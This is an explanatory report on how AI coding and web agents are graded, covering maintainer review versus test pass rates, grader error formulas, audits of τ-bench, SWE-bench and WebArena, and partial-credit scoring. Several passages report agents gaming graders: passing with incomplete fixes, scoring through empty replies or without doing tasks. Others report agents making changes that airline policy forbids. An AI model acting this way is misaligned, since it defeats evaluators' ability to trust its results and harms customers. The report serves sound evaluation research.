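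A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, goes much further and concludes that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It tested how well different lines predicted each model's acceptance rate from the other models' rates, and a flat line did better than a rising one. Five data points can't support that conclusion, because with so few, a flat line can easily predict better just by having only one number to estimate. An acceptance rate also misses progress such as Claude Opus 4's, where patches went from failing the tests to needing only a clean-up.

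### Which of the study's limits would shrink the gap?

METR's agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. A chance to revise would almost certainly shrink the gap, especially for patches whose only fault was style. But maintainers would have to supply the feedback, and many are short of time. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those who run projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that close to a third of incoming changes were low quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their main worry. An acceptance rate after several rounds of review would partly measure the reviewers' effort.

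The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only four reviewers, but the small number doesn't obviously exaggerate it. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

Asking reviewers to overlook missing tests made the gap smaller than it would be in practice. In the August study, all four patches that passed the human's tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Other choices may have made the gap look larger. For example, a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had already merged, which would raise the 68% baseline and lower the agents' adjusted scores.

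METR also assumed that no maintainer would accept a patch that failed the tests. Reviewers checked 31 failed patches across 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. Correcting for this changed the results little, but the 31 patches weren't a random sample. OpenAI has also withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, because of faulty tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

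Maintainers make mistakes too, so a measurement is better evidence for a claim about speed than a reviewer's approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software faster. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had worked.

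### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and specified what they would require before merging a solution. Tests, scripts and a model judge check each solution against those requirements. A patch that breaks any essential requirement, or "blocker", scores zero, while other patches earn points for meeting further criteria.

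In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The share of patches that cleared every blocker is at least as high, because a patch can clear them all and still lose points.

The blockers can be demanding. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the others directly to the screen. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will move. FrontierCode therefore fails the patch, although it would pass ordinary tests.

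Newer models do better. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* listed 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest 100 tasks. That score is only loosely comparable with June's 34.3%, because the newer version gives zero to trials that made unfair use of the internet, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes. Neither figure updates METR's gap, which would require a test-only score for the same patches and an acceptance rate for human work.

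According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 real security bugs from 84 projects and scored the same patches by two standards, both automatic. Many security-patching benchmarks check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. The newest Claude model they tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but it passed the tests that the maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. For one bug in the programming language PHP, a patch could stop the crash by rejecting any unusual input, but this also blocked calls that PHP is supposed to handle. So a large gap between the two scores can remain with 2026 models when the grader checks only one symptom. The result is weaker evidence about graders that already run the maintainers' tests, as SWE-bench Verified's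 does.

### When does the process matter if the result is right?

An agent can also work in a disorderly way and still produce a patch that passes. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, looked for such cases in SWE-bench Verified trials, using eight models in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They labelled each action as exploring the code, changing it, checking the change or bookkeeping. For each task, they merged several successful trials into a map of routes known to work, then scored every other trial from 0 to 100, mostly on how well it matched the map and how orderly it was.

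Of 1,136 passing trials on 47 tasks, they classed 20.2% as "Ideal", 69.1% as "Solid" and 10.7% as "Lucky Passes". The last group consists of the 122 trials that scored below 47. That threshold came from a pilot study, where it best separated passing trials from failing ones, but the pilot used a different formula for the score. The 10.7% therefore depends heavily on where the researchers drew the line. Their breakdown of the 122 is more informative:

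| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| An incomplete fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| A short fix that the agent never checked | 19 |
| An unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 41 incomplete fixes didn't produce the right result, so the problem there is with the tests. The 15 unusual approaches have no obvious flaws. In the remaining 66 trials, or 5.8% of the passes, the agent seems to have reached a good result by a poor method.

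A user who receives one finished patch and reviews it carefully has little reason to care how the agent produced it, beyond the time and money spent. The agent's method matters more where mistakes are permanent or tests are expensive, because the agent can't keep trying until something works. It also matters to developers who train new models on successful trials, since filtering by pass rate also keeps trials in which the agent succeeded aimlessly. Sahoo and colleagues add that agents that rely on trial and error may behave unpredictably in large projects. This is plausible, but testing it would mean checking whether those agents fail more often on later tasks.

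A low process score isn't always a bad sign. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its trials, and 18.7% of those passes were "lucky", compared with 0.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate share of the short, unchecked fixes, which the researchers blame on overconfidence. But a strong model might also skip the check because the bug is easy, and the score doesn't distinguish overconfidence from an easy bug.

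### What a test-based pass rate estimates

The share of an agent's work that a user could accept without changes is

P(usable) = P(pass) × P(usable | pass) + P(fail) × P(usable | fail)

The benchmark reports only P(pass). If the tests rarely reject good work, P(pass) is roughly a ceiling on P(usable). In METR's March study, about 58% of attempts passed and maintainers accepted about 40% of those, so about 23% of attempts both passed and were accepted. The 58% is a fair estimate of how often an agent's first attempt will behave as the tests require on similar tasks. The 23% also reflects whether people would accept the work, which depends on who is judging it.

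Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may accept nearly any code that passes, but a team that has to build on the code for years has more reason to reject it. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, by a software company's chief executive, describes an experiment called SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extended their own code as the requirements changed. The code became more repetitive in 89.8% of runs, and no agent solved any of the 20 problems from start to finish.

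In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks with AI tools, even though the best models at the time could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. Time spent on review and repair may also help explain this slowdown. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that a follow-up with newer tools gave an unreliable signal, so it is unclear whether the slowdown persists.

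The share of passing work that is usable can also differ between agents, so a higher pass rate doesn't guarantee more usable work. In METR's March study, GPT-5 had a slightly longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 when measured by the tests (39 minutes against 35), but a shorter one when measured by maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4). The estimates are too noisy to establish which model was better, but the test results alone would not have shown that the order was in doubt.

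## How often does the grader give the wrong verdict?

Maintainers' verdicts often differ from test results because the two are based on different standards. A grader can also misapply its own standard, which produces false passes and false fails. An evaluator who knows how often each error happens can calculate the true success rate from the published score.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

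Let p be the share of trials in which the agent really did the task. FN is the share of those successes that the grader fails, and FP is the share of the real failures that it passes. The observed score is then

s = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

Gathering the terms in p gives s = FP + p(1 − FN − FP), and therefore

p = (s − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

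Suppose an agent scores 60%. If the grader fails 15% of good work and passes 5% of bad work, the true success rate is (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05), or about 69%. If it fails only 5% of good work but passes 20% of bad work, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or about 53%. So two agents that both score 60% could have true success rates about 15 points apart.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With FN at 10% and FP at 15%, the measured and true rates can both be 60%, although 12% of the verdicts are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests recommendations instead of agents, has a real example. Its model judge made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. Such errors hardly matter to someone who only wants the rate, but they matter to a developer who studies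 individual failures or trains a model on individual passes.

If a grader has the same error rates for two agents, A and B, the formula gives

s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B)(1 − FN − FP)

As long as FN and FP add up to less than 1, such errors shrink the measured gap between the agents without reversing their order. With FN at 15% and FP at 5%, a true lead of 10 points appears as 8. Apart from chance, the order can change only if the grader's error rates differ between the agents, for example because one of them writes its answers in a format the grader wasn't designed to handle.

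However, the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If FN and FP are both 40%, the denominator is 0.2, and a one-point error in s becomes a five-point error in p. The error rates must also come from enough checked examples. In the recommendation study, one of the rates for a film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

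### The checklist's audit of ten benchmarks

The largest false-pass rates on record come from the paper that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Zhu and colleagues started with 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won academic awards, and assessed ten that were open source. Where the checklist revealed a fault, they ran experiments to measure its effect. They also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. The table gives the main results in percentage points.

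| Benchmark | Fault in the grader | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Passes an unchanged database when the request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| WebArena | Ignores irrelevant text around an answer, and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| KernelBench | Varies the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 too high |
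| CVE-Bench | Treats a command's appearance in a log as proof that the attack worked | About 33 too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Looks for page elements that websites have since changed | 28 too low, for one agent |

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Some tasks deliberately contain requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. These make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The grader passes such a task if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that only sends empty replies passes all of them. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

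This fault could add at most 38 points to an airline score. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and declines the request also leaves the database unchanged, and it should pass. How much the fault adds depends on how often an agent leaves the database unchanged for the wrong reason, such as getting confused or giving up, and the final state doesn't show why the agent made no changes.

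KernelBench tests whether models can write kernels, which are small, fast programs for graphics processors. A kernel may work for the one input shape the grader tries and fail for others. The 31-point figure comes from re-examining a set of kernels that another team published, so a model that writes more general code would gain less from this fault.

Even a few false passes can distort rankings when agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct patch, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. They also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them.

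The checklist's marks are a poor guide to the size of these errors. The project website for Zhu, Jin and colleagues' *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists τ-bench at 65.4 out of 100 and WebArena at 45.4, although the fault in WebArena changes scores by at most about 5 points. Each item on the checklist counts equally, whether it affects one task or a third of them.

### Which faults have developers repaired?

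Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench themselves, and several teams have worked on fixing τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) describes an audit of both domains that found contradictory booking policies and requests such as "pay with the credit card" from customers with several cards, and it calls the corrected version τ-Bench Verified. HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, dropped tasks. Its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version with the remaining 26. In March 2026 τ-bench's maintainers released corrected tasks as τ³-bench and marked the original as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

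These repairs may not stop agents from passing tasks by doing nothing. HAL's reasons for dropping tasks include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous requests and dates in the past. A task with an impossible request could have none of these faults, and an agent that sends empty replies could still pass it.

WebArena also now has a repaired edition, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers and graders that give the same verdict every time, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). Some agent developers have made their own repairs. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 of WebArena's tasks and changed how the benchmark judges answers. These corrections may all be right, but scores under the changed rules aren't directly comparable with scores from the original grader.

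Zhu and colleagues do not report any fixes to KernelBench or SWE-Lancer, so anyone quoting a score from either benchmark should check which version of the grader produced it.

### What a model judge misses

A company that uses an agent with real customers has no answer key, so it often relies on a model judge that reads the conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge with the benchmark's own grader on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. When the judge saw the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the grader on only 56.2% of conversations, so a judge can be consistent without measuring what the grader measures.

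The 56.2% doesn't show which of the two is wrong, so Im had two people label 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbids, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, probably because the conversations ended smoothly. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger model passed none of the 11, which lowered FP, but it failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly, which raised FN.

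A simple rule caught all 11. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. But the rule relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and the judge isn't given that key. A company with real customers doesn't have one. Eleven cases are too few for a precise error rate. WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of web tasks, but those tasks are easier to judge in one respect because they come without a policy document.

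τ²-bench's own grader misses some violations too. Im cites a study of its airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy, even though the final state matched the answer key.

### How many recorded fails are wrong?

Dong and colleagues looked for the opposite error by checking whether agents had really failed in 150 public trials that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every trial from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then separately reviewed the 74 trials on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed.

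The audit found wrong verdicts in trials where the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in trials where the task was broken and no agent could have done it. The paper gives a 95% interval only for the total; the other intervals were calculated from its counts using the same method.

| Benchmark | Fails audited | Good result rejected | Task broken | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
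|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

The intervals for the five benchmarks all overlap, so these samples can't establish which grader is worst. WorkArena, which tests agents on office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, had no detected errors, but up to about one in seven of its recorded failures could be wrong.

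The causes of wrong verdicts differ more clearly between benchmarks than the error rates do. WebArena's graders rejected good answers whose text didn't match the expected text, including a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld's graders missed valid solutions that their designers hadn't foreseen. One OSWorld task also required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. In AssistantBench, which runs on the live web, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work.

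The measured error rate also depends on who checks the verdicts. On the 104 trials that everyone reviewed, one model judged 7.7% of the fail verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20.2% wrong. The other model and the other group both put the figure at 13.5%. These were mostly the hard cases, so disagreement across all 150 trials would presumably be smaller. Without screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 wrongly rejected results, instead of 14 and 10.

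### Why a share of fails is not FN

Using Dong and colleagues' 15.3% as FN in the formula would be a mistake. Part of it comes from broken tasks, where the agent had no success for the grader to miss. The remaining 10.7% is a share of recorded fails, whereas FN is a share of real successes.

Let w be the share of recorded fails that reject good work. Of all trials, w(1 − s) are then successes that the grader failed. If every recorded pass is correct, the real successes add up to s + w(1 − s), and so

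FN = w(1 − s) / (s + w(1 − s))

If 10.7% of recorded fails are wrong (w), the share of real successes recorded as fails (FN) is about 30% for an agent that scores 20%, about 7% for one that scores 60%, and about 1% for one that scores 90%. FN is higher for weak agents because they have many recorded fails and few successes, so even a small share of wrong fails makes up a large share of their real successes.

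In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance. People then reviewed every trial that the original grader had marked as failed.

| Setting | Passes recorded | Fails recorded | Fails that were wrong | Share of fails | Share of real successes (FN) |
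|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 116 | 9 | 7.8% | 15.5% |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 | 116 | 12 | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| 25 actions | 43 | 122 | 14 | 11.5% | 24.6% |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 | 114 | 12 | 10.5% | 19.0% |

About one recorded fail in ten was wrong, but these errors made up between a sixth and a quarter of the agent's successes. They also distorted a comparison between settings. Without guidance, the agent appeared to complete 43 tasks when allowed more actions and 49 when allowed fewer. After the review, the counts were 57 and 58. Some agents had reached a correct result and then ended the trial in a way the grader didn't accept, which may explain why the grader missed more successes in the longer trials.

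Gan and colleagues reviewed only fails, so their corrections could only raise a score. Dong and colleagues' audit has the same limit. Because neither review included recorded passes, neither can show how many of those passes were wrong.

False passes can change whether a score should be corrected up or down. If an agent scores 60% on 1,000 trials and 10.7% of the 400 recorded fails are really successes, about 43 successes were missed. The true success rate is then 64.3% if all 600 passes are correct, but 58.3% if 60 of them are false. The score is too low if fewer than about 7% of the passes are false and too high if more are.

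An auditor who samples both groups can avoid the fragile division in the first formula. If v is the share of recorded passes that are false, then

p = s(1 − v) + (1 − s)w

Each agent needs its own audit to measure v and w, because both change with the agent's success rate. FN and FP can carry over from one agent to another if the grader treats both agents alike.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

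OpenAI also began with failures when it audited SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault a reviewer reported.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not. A solution to one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, could pass only if it included a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

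The 59.4% is the faulty share of the 138 audited tasks. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. Nobody audited the other 362 in this exercise, so 16.4% is a minimum. If no agent could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks of this kind that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning referred to release notes that revealed a detail the tests required, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the model had seen the material in training. Failing such a task is therefore weak evidence about an agent's skill, and an agent that passes may only be recalling its training data.

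OpenAI doesn't report how often the six reviewers agreed. Expert review had already missed many faults in 2024, when OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove these problems and had three engineers check every candidate task. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI's second audit covered the successor, SWE-bench Pro. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

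The engineers' labels for what was wrong matched the agents' in 74% of cases. The biggest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming an opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, and any faults there would raise the total.

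Models can pass some "broken" tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks. If 27.4% of them are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. A broken task can produce a false pass if its tests check too little, or a false fail if they are too strict. OpenAI's 30% therefore can't be used as FN or FP, and it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

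### When the grader never runs

HAL's leaderboard for τ-bench's airline tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists OpenAI's o4-mini twice at the same high reasoning setting, with scores of 56% and 18%. One entry uses Tool-Calling, a harness written for this benchmark, and the other uses Generalist, a harness meant for many kinds of task. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) shows that a grading fault caused much of the difference between the harnesses.

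τ-bench grades a conversation only once it formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sends a closing message and exits before any such reply. The grader then never runs, and the software stores the trial as a failure. Only 51% of Generalist's conversations reached the grader, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's.

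Liu replayed the saved actions in a copy of the airline's database and applied τ-bench's usual rule. The comparison covers nine models and the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, closing a 13-point gap with Tool-Calling. By that rule, the leaderboard had missed about 30% of Generalist's successes (13 of every 43) and almost none of Tool-Calling's. Because the error rates were unequal, grading every trial changed which run ranked higher in 48 of the 351 pairs among 27 runs.

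Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database. τ-bench passes these whenever the database stays unchanged, which is how the agent that did nothing scored 38%. Liu treated both harnesses alike, so the comparison is fair, but 43% may overstate the success rate. The evidence is firmer for tasks that require a change. Generalist rose from 28% to 33% on those tasks, and each of the 23 newly passed trials included the required change.

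τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution to work out the right final state, and HAL's software saved those steps in its records as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had done nothing, but the record showed a complete and correct solution. Anyone who checked verdicts by reading these records could have mistaken the grader's work for the agent's. HAL's cost figures were also wrong for many runs, with 70 of 134 showing exactly double the real amount.

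Liu then regraded old trials with newer software. τ²-bench's maintainers had changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to 800 saved trials reversed 77 verdicts and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. An announced correction to the banking tasks lifted Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the telecom tasks, the software misread four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed them as ordinary results.

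Liu is the paper's only author, but HAL's maintainers reproduced the three faults in their leaderboard within five weeks. They now describe Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound, but the scores haven't changed. As of 3 November 2026, τ²-bench's maintainers hadn't replied to Liu's report. Liu had to correct the first version of the audit because its test for whether the grader had run missed 73 of Generalist's graded conversations. Liu recommends publishing the share of trials that the grader actually checked. If the entry had read "30%, with 51% graded", readers would have known not to blame the harness.

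## What does partial credit do to a score?

A grader that judges every detail correctly still needs a rule for scoring work that is only partly right. Suppose an agent buys a ticket from York to Edinburgh for one adult, fully refundable and at the lowest such fare, but for Saturday instead of Friday. It has met four of the five requirements, and the trial can score anything from 0 to 100% depending on the rule.

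In the table, x_j is 1 if the agent met requirement j and 0 if it didn't, n is the number of requirements, and w_j is the weight of requirement j. The weights add up to 1.

| Rule | Score for one trial | The Saturday ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion | 1 if every x_j is 1, otherwise 0 | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints | (1/n) × Σx_j | 80% |
| Weighted rubric | Σ(w_j × x_j) | 60%, if the date weighs 0.4 and the rest 0.15 each |
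| Pass mark on a rubric | 1 if Σ(w_j × x_j) ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | 100%, with equal weights and τ = 0.75 |
| Gate-and-score | g × Σ(w_j × x_j), where g is 1 if a precondition holds and 0 if not | 0%, if the precondition is the right date |

The pass mark is easy to overlook, because it turns a partly finished task into a complete success.

An agent that books the right day but misses a fare that is £5 cheaper also meets four of the five requirements. The customer could use that ticket but not the Saturday one. With equal weights, both trials score 80%, so separating them requires unequal weights or a gate.

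Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional work, most often uses gate-and-score. In one of its tasks, the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. The grader simulates the cutting and gives zero if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part. Otherwise it samples 10,000 points on the surface of the finished part and, as Sun and colleagues explain, calculates

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm of the reference) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

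A part that is 1 mm out everywhere therefore scores 30%, whether or not it would fit the machine it was made for.

### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a task has ten steps that the agent must do in order, each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and the first failure ends the trial. The agent finishes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It completes step j with probability 0.9^j, so its average progress is

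(1/10) × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 59%

If a task has n steps and an agent completes each step it attempts with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. When a failed step ends the attempt, the average share of steps completed is p(1 − p^n) / (n(1 − p)). If the agent can still do the later steps after a failure, as with ten separate boxes on a form, the average share is p.

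| Chance of success per step | Full completion | Average progress, first failure ends the trial | Average share done, failures don't block later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 70% | 3% | 23% | 70% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Easy early steps widen the gap between average progress and full completion. Suppose the first five steps always succeed, because they only involve opening the site and filling in a search form, and the last five succeed with probability 0.81 each. Full completion is still 35%, but average progress rises from 59% to 78%.

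Weights can distort the score further. The same agent averages 91% if the five easy steps carry 80% of the points, and 64% if the five hard steps do. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether an agent finishes nearly every time or about a third of the time.

### From 20.6% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators introduced OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld, in June (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails, some of which arrive while it is working. The grader checks the computer's final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. A task counts as fully completed only if it scores 1, and the partial score is the average task score across all 108, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026).

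The makers published both figures for each agent. "Batched" agents can take several actions before looking at the screen again.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% |
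| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action at a time | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, one action at a time | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Four of these entries have partial scores within a point of each other, at about 49%, but their full-completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. GPT-5.5 has the highest partial score of the four but the lowest full-completion rate.

The paper's figures don't fit well with its conclusion that extra computing raises partial credit but not completion. Claude Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was 5.3 points higher and its full-completion rate was 7.6 points higher. These are different models, so the comparison can't show how much extra computing contributed to either difference.

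In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. That score includes partial credit, according to Tabbit, a web page that summarises the results table. It is more than three times the best June result without partial credit, 20.6%, but the same June runs score 54.8% with partial credit. The change in scoring rule therefore accounts for about 34 of the 52 points between 20.6% and 72.6%.

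The remaining 18 points aren't a clean measure of progress either. Tabbit says OpenAI's result came from the "offline set" of the benchmark's August version, whereas XLANG Lab used all 108 tasks of the June version. OpenAI's own comparison is safer. It reports 65.7% for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts Astra about 7 points ahead. Astra also took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, compared with 75 for Sol.

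The ten-step formula can't convert a partial score into a full-completion rate. With 27 equal steps in sequence, GPT-5.5's partial score of 49.5% would imply that it finished about 21% of the tasks, but it finished 13.0%. The same calculation gives about 52% for Astra, which could be just as inaccurate.

Partial scores can also depend on a judge. Model judges contribute 11.53% of the total points in OSWorld 2.0, and up to half in a single task. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and as the simulated user who answers the agent's questions. *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen 3.7-Plus for both roles and for the agent itself. Its agent could also run shell commands, which most of the official baselines couldn't. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the harness, the simulated user or the judge.

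### Pass rates and mean scores in Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues also publish both measures. Their pass rate is the share of tasks that receive full credit, and their mean score averages the partial credit. They sort the public tasks into three groups: Near-Term, which current agents can partly complete; Full-Spectrum, which covers every subfield; and Last-Exam, the hardest. Each cell gives the pass rate followed by the mean score, in percent.

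| Harness and model | Near-Term, 67 tasks | Full-Spectrum, 55 tasks | Last-Exam, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 / 64.7 | 22.7 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 11.2 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 / 67.4 | 23.6 / 41.1 | 2.6 / 12.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3 / 63.4 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 0.0 / 5.2 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9 / 61.2 | 20.0 / 37.6 | 2.6 / 11.4 |

Codex finishes more of the Near-Term tasks than ALE-Claw, a simplified harness the researchers built, but its mean score is 2.7 points lower. That difference may be chance, because Codex's mean has a standard deviation of about 2 points. On the hardest tasks, Codex and Claude Code both finish nothing, so a pass rate can't separate them, but their mean scores are 11.2% and 5.2%.

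A newer result from Tabbit gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam without specifying whether this is a pass rate or a mean score. The best pass rate in June was 24.0%, for Codex with GPT-5.5. Averaging its mean scores on the three groups of tasks, weighted by number of tasks, gives about 42%, although a few tasks belong to two groups and are counted twice. Astra's lead over Codex with GPT-5.5 is therefore about 35 points if 59.3% is a pass rate and about 17 if it is a mean score.

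### How much does the pass mark matter?

Claw-Eval is a set of 300 tasks that range from office work to video editing and professional consultations with a simulated client. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, score each trial as

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

The completion score comes from a weighted rubric that averages 7.2 items per task. Evaluators also cause tool errors on purpose, and robustness is the share of affected tool types that the agent later gets to work. Safety falls to 0 if the agent takes an action the task forbids. A trial passes if its score reaches 0.75.

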